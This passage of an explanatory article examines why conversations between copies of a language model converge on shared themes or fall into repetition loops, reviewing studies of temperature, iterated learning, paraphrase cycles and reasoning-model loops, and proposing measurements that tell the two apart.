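| 0.5 | 0.28% | 0.0025% | 2% | 8% | 99% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 30% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 6.6% | 64% | 74% | 74% |

At turn 30, temperatures 1 and 2 give the same result, so an experimenter who looked only at that turn would conclude that temperature had no effect. At turn 7, the higher temperature appears to favor the theme, but in the long run it makes the theme less common. At temperature 0.5, the theme seems rare throughout a 30-turn experiment, although nearly every run would eventually settle on it.

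These reversals depend on the assumption that entering the theme requires an unlikely token. If the most likely token led into the theme, lowering the temperature would bring the dialogue there sooner and keep it there longer. Finding out which case applies to a given model requires measurement, because neither the softmax formula nor the theorem determines it.

### What chains of learners suggest

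Research on language evolution suggests why a chain might favor one destination. In iterated learning, one learner hears some sentences, infers which language they came from and produces new sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that every learner starts with the same prior, the probability it gives each language before hearing anything, and updates it with Bayes' rule to get a posterior.

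If each learner samples a language from the posterior, the chain converges to the prior, as long as it has no sinks. In the long run, the first speaker's language doesn't matter, because the first sentences are a single piece of evidence while the prior influences every learner in the chain. The number of sentences and the rate of errors don't affect the long-run result either.

The result changes if each learner picks the language with the highest posterior probability. In one of Griffiths and Kalish's examples, a learner observes one response to an object and chooses between two languages. Suppose the prior favors language 1 by 60 to 40, the languages agree on half of the objects, and speakers make errors 5 percent of the time. Learners who sample from the posterior end up using language 1 in 60 percent of cases, while the formula gives 95 percent for learners who pick the most probable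 language.

When the languages agree, the response contains no information about which one the speaker used. A learner who samples then chooses language 1 in 60 percent of cases, matching the prior, while a learner who picks the likeliest option always chooses it. With these settings, any prior between 50 and 95 percent in favor of language 1 leads to the same 95 percent for the second learner.

In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found a larger effect in a model with 256 possible languages. Four were completely regular, with a combined prior probability of 2.3 percent. When learners picked the most likely language after hearing ten examples, the regular languages had a combined share of 58 percent. With only three examples, their share was 84 percent. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths published a longer version of this analysis in 2007.

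If dialogues behave like this, a mild preference could produce a theme that appears in nearly every run. Almost all of the Claude Opus 4 conversations turned to consciousness, but that would not then show that the model is strongly inclined toward the subject, because each reply could have amplified a weak inclination.

### How far the analogy with temperature goes

The correspondence is exact for a single choice, because dividing the scores by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At temperature 1, the model chooses like a learner who samples, and near zero it chooses like one who picks the most likely option. Lower temperatures should therefore exaggerate a model's preferences, as they do in the long-run column of the table.

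A message consists of many tokens, though, and picking the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely message. Suppose the first token of a reply is "The" with probability 0.6 or "I" with probability 0.4, and that "The" has two equally likely continuations while "I" has only one. Greedy decoding starts with "The", but each reply that begins that way has a probability of only 0.3, while the reply that begins with "I" has a probability of 0.4.

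A chat model at temperature 1 may also behave as if it always picked the most likely option. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) gave models the result of ten coin flips and asked how many heads to expect in 100. A program then simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate and gave the result to the model, and the process repeated. GPT-4o mini mostly scaled up the result it was given, predicting about 30 heads in 100 after three in ten. The random flips then carried the chain to all heads or all tails, where it stayed. A chain that started with three heads had about a 30 percent chance of ending at all heads.

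Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used this method in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* to measure what models assume in advance. Cui and Yu show that the method can produce chains that end at all heads or all tails even when the model does not expect most coins to be completely biased. Such an ending alone therefore does not show that a model has that expectation.

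At the same temperature, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead settled around 50 percent heads from every starting point. When asked how long a person of a given age would live, all the models, including GPT-4o mini, reached similar answers wherever they started. So whether a model acts like a learner who samples depends on the model and the task as well as the temperature. Cui and Yu tested only these two tasks, on models from 2024.

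Each learner in these chains also learns from only one predecessor, whereas each copy in a dialogue rereads many messages by both participants. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, studied large populations in which each learner hears several speakers. Even when learners sampled, the population no longer converged to the prior. One language took over, because a learner who hears mostly one language is disproportionately likely to choose it. When one language had a 60 percent prior and each learner heard three sentences, that language took over if at least about 45 percent of the population spoke it at the start. Otherwise, the other language took over.

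A dialogue with a long history may resemble Smith's populations more than a simple chain. If so, its opening messages could determine which theme takes over, even at temperature 1. Smith also found that hearing more sentences made the winning language more dominant, while for Dowman and colleagues' learners, hearing fewer strengthened the bias. So we can't tell from theory alone whether showing the copies less of their history would make them more or less likely to converge.

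Both kinds of chain differ from model collapse, in which developers train new models on the output of older ones and rare material disappears. Riis (2026) analyzes this process in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, using simple models that predict each word from the previous few. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words and the next training text consists of 10,000 generated words, the word has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in it. If the new text completely replaces the old, the missing word is then lost permanently. In a dialogue, the model doesn't change, so a subject that has been missing for 100 turns can still come back, unless the sampling cutoff rules it out.

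## What changing the temperature does to the theme

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that changing the temperature of a free-running dialogue between 0 and 0.9 had little measurable effect on what the four models they tested talked about. At 2.0, two of the models used a much wider range of words than at 0, but their separate runs became almost indistinguishable in meaning. The test was part of a larger study of ways to keep model conversations varied, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*.

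### How the test worked

Kong and colleagues put three copies of the same model into a conversation with no topic, task or assigned roles. In the prompt, they gave each copy a name, listed the other two, and told it that it existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could take any action it wanted.

In each round, the copies spoke in random order. Another model judged whether each message addressed the others, and if it did, both of the others wrote a reaction. A round could therefore contain three to nine messages, or a few more when the copies formed a group. The study's longer runs averaged about seven messages per round, so 200 rounds come to roughly 1,400 turns, compared with 30 in the Claude Opus 4 dialogues.

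The temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0, with 0.9 as the default. The models were Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model had three runs of 200 rounds at each temperature, for 60 runs in all.

To measure meaning, the team used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (3,072 of them in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They made one embedding for every block of ten rounds and compared the embeddings by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists. A distance of 0.02 corresponds to an angle of 11 degrees, and 0.45 to 57 degrees. The two measures are

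$$D_{\text{within}}(t) = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_1), \qquad D_{\text{cross}}(t) = 1 - \cos\left(e_t^{(i)}, e_t^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of block t, and i and j are two runs. Within-run diversity is how far a run has moved from its first ten rounds. Cross-run diversity is how far apart two runs are at the same point, averaged over the three pairs.

### More words, less variety

As temperature rose from 0 to 2.0, the number of different words grew about 36-fold in Phi-4 and 21-fold in GPT-4-mini, while both measures of diversity in meaning fell close to zero. Kong and colleagues report the values at 0 and 2.0. The approximate values in between follow from the differences they give between each temperature and 0.9.

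| Temperature | Phi-4, within runs | Phi-4, across runs | GPT-4-mini, within runs | GPT-4-mini, across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

At temperature 2.0, much of the text is unreadable. One Phi-4 message from round 2 begins "As hypothetical elic operatives Celest models elect pang identifier", and a GPT-4-mini message from round 107 mixes several languages and scripts. Garbled text like this accounts for the growth in vocabulary.

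It also changes what the low distances mean. If a run is already nonsense in round 2, its first block is nonsense too, so the within-run measure compares later nonsense with earlier nonsense. Two separate runs are then large random samples from much the same vocabulary, and an embedding model may place them close together even though neither has a theme. The near-zero values at a temperature of 2.0 are therefore poor evidence of thematic convergence, even if embeddings are reliable for incoherent text, which is uncertain.

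The result at 1.2 is harder to interpret. Most of the drop in cross-run diversity occurs between 0.9 and 1.2, from 0.36 to 0.10 in Phi-4 and from 0.28 to 0.13 in GPT-4-mini. If the text at 1.2 is still coherent, a modest increase in temperature led separate runs to the same subject, which is possible in principle because a higher temperature can bring a dialogue to a theme sooner. If it is already becoming incoherent, the drop is an early stage of what happens at 2.0. Kong and colleagues print sample texts only from 2.0, so readers can't check which is the case. They also tested nothing between 0.9 and 1.2, so the numbers don't show whether the change is gradual or sudden.

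The other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, showed no statistically significant change in either direction. Of the 32 comparisons with the default temperature (four temperatures, two measures and four models), five remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and all five were declines in Phi-4 or GPT-4-mini at temperature 1.2 or 2.0. In round 187 at temperature 2.0, a DeepSeek-V3 message still contained odd but grammatical phrases such as "a helix of quiet static breathing glyphs".

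One possible reason is that DeepSeek-V3's token probabilities are more sharply peaked. Another is the sampling cutoff. Kong and colleagues say only that their other decoding settings were defaults, so the drop in Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini may depend on the cutoff as well as the temperature.

### The inverted U within runs

Kong and colleagues describe temperature's effect on within-run diversity as roughly an inverted U, with the most movement at intermediate temperatures. Compared with temperature 0.9, diversity averaged over the four models was 0.02 lower at 0 and 1.2, 0.01 lower at 0.5, and 0.07 lower at 2.0.

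The team's explanation is that a conversation needs both variation and coherence to progress. At temperature 0, the copies introduce little that is new. They introduce plenty at 2.0, but can't develop an idea over several messages if the messages make no sense. At a moderate temperature, a copy can bring up something unexpected and the others can respond to it. The team offers this as a description of the pattern and does not claim to have established the mechanism.

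The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. Within-run diversity was highest at a temperature of 0.5 for GPT-4-mini, 0.9 for Phi-4 and Luna, and 1.2 for DeepSeek-V3. Phi-4's values fall, rise and fall again between 0 and 1.2, which looks more like noise from having three runs per temperature than a curve. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 increased diversity by 0.004 to 0.03, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The fall at 2.0 is better supported, but only Phi-4's remained significant after the correction.

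A separate mathematical argument gives some reason to expect a peak in the middle. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) asks when two nearly identical states of a feedback loop drift apart. The calculation uses the expected embedding of the next token, which is an average over all tokens weighted by their probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small change in the gap between their scores moves this average by an amount proportional to

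$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

When the temperature is very low, p is almost 1, so the numerator is close to 0. When it is very high, dividing by T makes the result small. With a score gap of 2 points, for example, the expression is 0.0002 at temperature 0.2, 0.105 at 1, 0.112 at 1.3 and 0.025 at 10. A small difference between two states has its largest effect at an intermediate temperature, so very low and very high temperatures both make chaotic behavior less likely.

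The calculation is only an analogy for a dialogue. An ordinary model samples one token and discards the rest, which adds randomness that keeps growing with temperature. The calculation also describes how quickly nearby states separate, while the inverted U describes how far a run moves from its start.

### Why runs still differ at temperature zero

Phi-4's three runs were further apart (0.45) at temperature 0 than at any other temperature, although one might expect a model's runs to be identical with sampling switched off.

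Kong and colleagues explain this by the copies' names. Each run starts with new names and identifiers, which become part of the text the copies read. The names appear to be meaningless strings of letters, since one DeepSeek-V3 transcript mentions a participant called RUMWW. But even a meaningless name can change the most likely next word somewhere in the first few messages, and later messages build on that change. The conversation can preserve or amplify the early difference, and at temperature 0 no later random draw will undo it.

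The speaking order varied as well as the names, since it was random in every round, and rounding on a shared server can occasionally change a token even at temperature 0. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it never repeated a run with the same names and the same order. It also doesn't establish that temperature 0 makes Phi-4's runs more diverse, because the increase over temperature 0.9 was not statistically significant (0.09, with a standard error of 0.06). The safer conclusion is that temperature 0 does not make separate dialogues agree.

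Two studies of model committees examine the same sensitivity more directly. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), five agents discuss a policy scenario with three options for 20 rounds. The experiment first confirms that the whole discussion can be replayed exactly, then tracks the effect of a single changed token through the later rounds. Exact replay shows that the same start leads to the same transcript, but not what a slightly different start would do. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) reports that instability in such committees is "not eliminated by deterministic execution alone", and argues that researchers have to measure stability rather than assume it at low temperature. Because both committees must reach a decision, these studies are evidence about whether small differences grow, but much weaker evidence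 about which theme an aimless conversation settles into.

Repeating a dialogue at temperature 0 with the same names and order measures how reproducible the software is. Changing only the names measures how much the final theme depends on irrelevant details of the opening. Three runs that differ in names, order and rounding errors measure some mixture of the two.

### Longer messages and a penalty for repetition

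Kong and colleagues varied several decoding settings, including temperature. They also raised the maximum message length from 200 tokens to 1,500, using the same four models.

Giving the copies more room to write did not significantly change within-run diversity in any model. Cross-run diversity fell in all four, by 0.08 in DeepSeek-V3, 0.10 in Luna, 0.20 in Phi-4 and a negligible 0.02 in GPT-4-mini, so if the extra room had any effect, it made separate conversations more alike.

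Part of this may come from the measurement. Longer messages put more text in each ten-round block, and averages over more text tend to be closer to each other. But that should also have reduced the distances within runs, which fell in two models and rose in the other two. So there may be a real effect on the conversations, though the study doesn't identify one.

The other change was a decoding method that actively steers away from what the copies have recently said. The team tried it on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. At each position, the method considers only the 5 to 15 most likely tokens, taking more of them when the model is more uncertain. It then scores each candidate token v:

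$$S(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p(v) - \alpha\,A(v)$$

Here p(v) is the token's probability, and A(v) is the similarity between the message with that token added and the most similar of up to six recent messages. The weight α also rises with the model's uncertainty, so the penalty is strongest when the model has several reasonable ways to continue. The software picks the token with the highest score.

The penalty increased the vocabulary but not the diversity of meaning. Mean within-run diversity was 0.144 without the penalty and 0.110 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Mean cross-run diversity fell by half, from 0.214 without the penalty to 0.108 with it, which was statistically significant.

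The method may have failed because its penalty uses only the run's own messages from the previous three rounds. A subject can return in the fourth round without penalty, so a run could rotate through a few familiar subjects, and nothing in the penalty pushes a run away from other runs. The comparison with ordinary decoding also changes both the penalty and the amount of randomness, since ordinary decoding draws tokens at random and this method always takes the best-scoring one. A third condition that always took the most likely token, with no penalty, would show whether the penalty or the reduced randomness brought the runs closer together.

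### Paraphrasing and translating in a loop

Simpler loops, where a model repeatedly rewrites a single text, show more clearly how temperature can affect convergence. The model sees only the latest version, so no long history builds up.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The models soon began to alternate between two versions. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that a US Senate voting rule "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

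To measure this, the team counted the character changes needed to turn each paraphrase into the one from two rounds earlier. On their scale, where 1 means the two are always identical, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences. The models tested ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 or more for some of the Qwen2.5 models.

Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini at temperatures of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The wording varied more at higher temperatures, but the alternation persisted at all four. It also persisted when they switched at random among differently worded instructions and when they alternated among four different models.

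However, their standard procedure limits randomness. It uses top-p at 0.9, generates ten candidate paraphrases each round and passes on the most probable one. Raising the temperature makes the candidates more varied, but choosing the most probable one removes some of that variation. Raising the temperature would be more likely to break the cycle in a loop that passed on a single random sample, as a dialogue does.

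The task also encourages a two-step cycle, because if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and going back is always a reasonable next move. Wang and colleagues found similar alternation in other tasks with this symmetry, such as translating back and forth. Conversation usually lacks it, because a question is rarely a natural reply to its own answer. Exchanges of thanks or farewells are an exception, which may be one reason dialogues get stuck in them.

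Temperature mattered more in a translation experiment in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated 30 short news articles from English to French and back, at temperatures of almost zero, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The team measured how much of the original survived by breaking each article into small factual statements and having another model check them against the first version.

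At a temperature of almost zero, the articles lost a little accuracy in the first two round trips and then stayed stable. They lost more at higher temperatures, and at 1.0 the decline continued throughout. The stable result is close to the deterministic case in the mathematical account. A model that always translates the same text the same way will stop changing an article once one round trip returns it unaltered. At 1.0, each round trip can introduce new errors, and nothing in the loop restores a lost fact.

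But facts can change while the subject stays the same. In another of the team's chains, run at default settings with Thai as the second language, an article started with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock. Almost every detail is wrong, but the story is still about a road accident, a heavy object and a sum of money. A measure of factual accuracy would show much more drift here than a measure of theme. So we can't conclude from the decline at temperature 1.0 that the articles changed their subjects.

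### Similar ideas at temperature 1.0

Three runs per temperature are too few to detect a modest effect on cross-run diversity. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, though they gave the models a task. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic in AI research for four rounds and then wrote a research proposal. The experiment used temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and at each temperature the copies were either equals or directed by one of them acting as a senior expert. Each of these six conditions had 50 separate discussions of each of 20 topics, for a total of 6,000 proposals.

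The team measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of entirely different items that would be as varied as the collection. Fifty identical proposals would score 1, and fifty with nothing in common would score 50. Groups of equals scored 3.39 at temperature 0.3 and 3.45 at 1.0. Groups with a leader scored 2.79 at both temperatures. Raising the temperature therefore had almost no effect, while appointing a leader lowered the score by at least 0.6.

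The scores are also low in absolute terms. At temperature 1.0, fifty independent discussions among equals produced only as much variety as three or four unrelated proposals would have. Some of the similarity is unavoidable, because all fifty share a topic and a five-heading format. Still, random sampling at temperature 1.0 did not lead the discussions to many different ideas.

Variety was lower at 0.7 than at 0.3 or 1.0, scoring 3.09 for equals and 2.29 with a leader, and the differences were statistically significant. There is no obvious reason why a middle temperature would produce the least variety. Chen and colleagues took the 0.7 results from an earlier part of the project and ran the other temperatures afresh, so something else may have changed between the two batches, such as the version of the model behind the service. Elsewhere in the paper, a group with the same label as the equals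 scores about 1.7 at 0.7, instead of 3.1. The comparison between 0.3 and 1.0 avoids the problem of differing batches because both sets of results come from the new runs.

Ko and Geiping tested a related source of variation in debates, the random seed rather than the temperature. They repeated selected debates between copies of the same model with three different seeds, so that the software drew different tokens. The repeated runs ended in comparable regions of the embedding space. Each model also still ended in its own region when they removed the instruction to argue for or against a position. In these 20-turn debates, the end point depended more on the model than on random sampling.

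This agrees with what Kong and colleagues found at temperatures of 0.9 or below. If a model's probabilities favor a few ideas strongly enough, sampling changes their wording and order but leaves the ideas much the same.

### The models that nobody swept

GPT-5.6 Luna is the only recent model in these temperature comparisons. Kong and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature on it in any of eight comparisons. Luna's probabilities may be so sharply peaked that even a temperature of 2.0 hardly changes the words it produces, or the service may have accepted the setting without applying it, as some others do. The size of Luna's vocabulary could help distinguish these explanations, because a temperature of 2.0 that took effect would probably bring in at least some unusual words.

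The same study ran two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for 1,000 rounds, but only at the default settings. The other comparisons used DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the comparisons tested whether the bliss state of Claude Opus 4 would persist at a different temperature.

Outside researchers can't fill this gap for commercial models that no longer accept a temperature setting, but they could run a finer comparison on an open model. Phi-4 would be a good place to start, with more than three runs at each of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the same names and speaking order throughout. The transcripts would then show whether its separate conversations converge while the sentences still make sense.

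## Telling a recurring theme from mechanical repetition

Two copies of a model that keep returning to the subject of gratitude can get the same similarity score as two copies that keep repeating one sentence of thanks. The recurring subject may reflect what the model favors, whereas the model may repeat a sentence only because it was already in the text the model was reading.

### How repetition feeds itself

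A phrase becomes more likely each time it appears in a model's input. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), researchers repeated the sentence "Answer is A" and measured the probability that the model would write "A" after the next "Answer is". The probability rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions made a sentence much more likely in every model they tested, and a single repeated token was enough to start the effect.

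*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) divided sentences into five groups by their initial probability and found that repetition raised the probability of the likelier ones more. Greedy decoding encourages loops because it produces these likelier sentences. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) measured the effect of repetition in text that models wrote themselves, and found that it was strong under greedy decoding and weaker with random sampling.

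The same thing happens in spoken conversation. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the history of two speech models. The more often it was inserted, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. In one of the models, the word that dominated a loop had become more frequent before the loop began.

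Entropy falls as one continuation comes to dominate. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 and the other half is spread evenly over 100 alternatives, which gives an entropy of 4.3 bits. If repetition raises the token's probability to 0.99, the entropy drops to 0.15 bits, and sampling almost always produces that token.

Induction heads seem to be part of the mechanism behind repetition. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier parts of its input, and an induction head uses this to copy. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives the standard definition: if the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. For example, if a dialogue already contains "calm harbors", a new "calm" makes "harbors" more likely to follow.

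Kong and colleagues looked for this copying in their free-running dialogues by feeding the finished transcripts through Llama 3 8B. They examined 759 places where a token reappeared after usually being followed by one particular token. The model scored that usual successor 3.9 points higher on average than other tokens that had followed the same token, which means odds of about 50 to 1 at temperature 1. The usual successor was the model's top prediction in 61 percent of cases.

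These results show that the transcripts are conducive to copying, but not that copying made the conversations converge. Some successors are common in ordinary English, as "York" is after "New", and would score well even if the model had no induction heads. A stronger test would be to disable those heads, run new conversations and check whether they still converge.

Induction heads may not explain every loop. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another kind that appears early in training and needs no repeated phrase to trigger it. In these loops, the model's attention collapses onto tokens with little content, such as line breaks. Researchers also disagree about whether the root cause is repetitive training text or the circuits in the trained network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) argues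 that nobody has yet compared enough independently trained models to settle this. The two explanations are compatible, because the training text influences which circuits form.

### Why reasoning models loop

The most detailed recent study of loops, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), covers single models solving mathematics problems. Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on problems from the AIME, an American high-school contest, at temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens) at least 20 times.

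All nine models looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76 percent, compared with 37 percent for a 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to hard problems and 13 percent of its responses to easy ones.

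A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore suspected errors in learning and built a small artificial task to see how such errors could cause loops. A model has to find its way through a network with five paths leading out of a central point. In the training examples, the probability at that point is 0.7 for taking the correct path and 0.3 for going back to the start.

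A model that can't tell the five paths apart splits the 0.7 probability of going forward evenly, giving each path 0.14. Going back is easy to learn, so it keeps its probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most likely single step, so it always goes back, even though the training examples usually went forward. When the team trained a small model on this task, it did get stuck moving between the start and the central point.

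The softmax formula shows why temperature helps only up to a point. With these six options, the model goes back 90 percent of the time at temperature 0.2 and 30 percent at temperature 1. The correct path's chance rises from 2 to 14 percent, but no temperature can raise it above one in six, its chance when all six options are equally likely. Raising the temperature doesn't correct the error, but it makes the model err at random instead of in a loop. In a version of the task that also included some exploration of wrong paths, the trained model needed an average of 67 steps at temperature 1, while a perfect learner needed 25. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

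Loops can begin without self-reinforcement. In another version of the task, all five paths were equally good, but the trained model slightly preferred some of them and kept choosing those. Its second-ranked option also stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never picks that option, so the model could not have been copying an earlier choice of it, and the preference was partly in the model already.

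In this small model at least, a little repetitive training text was enough to make loops self-reinforcing, and so harder to escape once they had begun. The team added looping examples to the training data for the five-path task, at a rate of one in a thousand. The probability of going back then climbed toward 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant.

A free-running dialogue has no correct path, but it may have a similar imbalance. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of changing the subject, spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, and a 30 percent chance of thanking its partner again. Each new subject has a probability of 0.07 percent, so if a single token determined the choice, greedy decoding would always choose thanks. This would happen even in a model that had learned human conversation perfectly, since people have many subjects to choose from. The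 comparison is speculative, because Pipis and colleagues didn't test dialogues, and the ordinary chat versions of some of their models hardly looped at all.

### Repeated paraphrasing: the wording converges because the meaning can't

Wang and colleagues found a different kind of loop, a two-step cycle that appeared over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, even at high temperatures. The model received only the latest version each time, so repeated phrases could not build up for induction heads to copy. The cycle must come from how the model rewrites a given sentence.

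Passing on the most probable of ten candidates each round helped keep the cycle going. Picking a candidate at random instead, which is closer to what happens in a dialogue, weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Picking the least probable candidate also weakened it, but the text drifted further from the original.

Other changes had uneven effects. On the team's scale for two-step repetition, where 1 is a perfect repeat, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 on paragraphs with the standard instruction and 0.67 when told to vary its vocabulary and sentence structure. In a separate comparison, replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping around 5 percent of the words lowered it to 0.62. When the model also saw the previous version and had to differ from it, the two-step cycle became a three-step one.

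Dialogues can have longer cycles too, so a test for repetition should compare each message with more than the two messages before it. It should also check that neighboring messages differ, because a text that had stopped changing would score a perfect 1 on the two-step scale without alternating.

The models also gave their own text higher probabilities as the rounds went on. Wang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is 1 when a model gives every token it writes a probability of 1 and rises as those probabilities fall. GPT-4o-mini's perplexity was 1.19 with the standard instruction, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.84 per token. Text written by other models also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B, so the versions they settled on were not peculiar to one model.

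None of this is evidence that the models have a favorite theme. They were instructed to preserve the meaning, so the subject had to stay the same from round 0 to round 15 and only the wording could converge.

### Four possible outcomes

Whether separate runs share a theme and whether the wording repeats within a run are independent questions, which gives four cases.

| Case | Do separate runs share a theme? | Does the wording repeat within runs? | Example |
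|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring theme | Yes | No | Every run turns to belonging, through rivers in one and old houses in another |
| Shared theme in loops | Yes | Yes | Every run ends in thanks, and each pair of copies repeats its own sentence |
| Separate loops | No | Yes | One pair repeats a line about climbing grades, another a line from a recipe |
| No shared outcome | No | No | One pair discusses physics while another tells a story |

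A single transcript can show whether wording repeats, but identifying a theme shared across runs requires comparing several transcripts. When runs have no shared outcome, each may have settled on its own subject or may still be moving between subjects. Measuring how much each run changes from one block of turns to the next distinguishes the two cases.

A run can also move from a recurring theme to mechanical repetition. One OpenThinker3-1.5B response first derived the same fact several times in different words, then began repeating a single statement and never stopped. A dialogue may do the same, its theme narrowing to one repeated sentence, as in some of the goodbyes that models exchange. Someone who analyzed only the last few turns would see a loop and miss the theme that led to it.

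### Tests that separate theme from repetition

Raising the temperature is the simplest test. A loop that depends on the model always choosing the most likely token should become rarer, as loops did in all the reasoning models. A theme should persist in different words as long as the text stays coherent. Kong and colleagues tested four models at temperatures between 0 and 0.9 and found little change in meaning.

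Starting a new run at a higher temperature tests whether a loop forms, while raising the temperature in the middle of a loop tests whether the dialogue can escape. Escaping a loop can be much harder than avoiding one. Suppose each token in a repeated 50-token message has a probability of 0.9999 at temperature 1, with one alternative. The chance that a message changes at all is 0.5 percent, and raising the temperature to 1.5 increases it to only 10 percent. One new word might not end the loop.

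Resampling from a late turn gives more information from a single run. For example, the experimenter keeps the history up to turn 40 and generates turn 41 fifty times. If the fifty messages are nearly identical, the history almost completely determines the wording. If the wording varies but the subject stays the same, the history determines only the theme. If the subjects differ too, the original run merely happened to be on its subject at turn 40. Continuing each version for another ten turns shows whether the differences last.

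A different model can also continue from the same point. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before its final loop, QwQ-32B made progress under greedy decoding and did not loop, so the text did not make the loop inevitable. If a replacement model in a dialogue experiment stayed on the theme but stopped repeating, that would show that the theme and the repetition have different causes.

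Resampling can't show how common a theme is, because all the continuations share one history. To measure that, the experimenter needs independent runs from several different seed prompts. If every run starts with a question about the sea, for example, the prompt could explain why harbors appear at turn 40.

Compression provides a measure of repetition that doesn't depend on the subject. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones. Kong and colleagues calculated how much each new block of text adds to the compressed size of the transcript:

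$$R_t = \frac{|W_t|}{C(H_{t-1}W_t) - C(H_{t-1})}$$

Here $|W_t|$ is the uncompressed size of the new block, $H_{t-1}$ is the earlier transcript, and C is the size after compression. A 1,200-byte message that adds 400 bytes to the compressed transcript has a ratio of 3. If it adds only 40 bytes, the ratio is 30, and almost all of the message has appeared before.

The ratio rose by an average of 4.1 between the early and late parts of the runs. To test whether this rise came from each run's own history or from the model's general style, the team also compressed the late text after transcripts from other runs of the same model. The advantage of using a run's own history over another run's grew only slightly (by 0.007 on the team's scale), so most of the rise in the ratio may come from phrases that a model uses in every run. Gzip also only finds repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about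 27 messages of 200 words, so it misses a passage that returns after a longer gap.

Token entropy can distinguish two kinds of repetition that compress to the same size. A model may repeat an old passage when several other continuations were plausible, or when almost nothing else was possible, and entropy is close to zero only in the second case. The experimenter should compute entropy from the probabilities at temperature 1, before any top-p cut, because both settings change entropy directly and would make runs hard to compare. If a commercial model doesn't reveal its probabilities, an open model can score the transcript instead, although this measures how predictable the text is to the open model rather than to the model that wrote it.

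The last test is to delete all but the first occurrence of each repeated passage, then have a person or model that hasn't seen the original label classify the theme again. If the theme disappears, it came from counting the same passage many times, much as a single Claude Opus 4 transcript supplied most of the spiral emojis in Anthropic's experiment.

Automated topic counts need this check as well. Kong and colleagues used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, on runs of 1,000 rounds. The effective number of topics per ten-round block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The decline remained when they changed the topic model's settings and adjusted for text length. But repeating a sentence also lowers this number, so a count without the repetitions would be better evidence that the conversations had narrowed.

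### When nonsense looks like convergence or diversity

An embedding model returns numbers for any text, including gibberish. In one experiment by Kong and colleagues, the incoherent runs of Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini at temperature 2.0 appeared almost identical in meaning. In another, incoherent text made runs look diverse.

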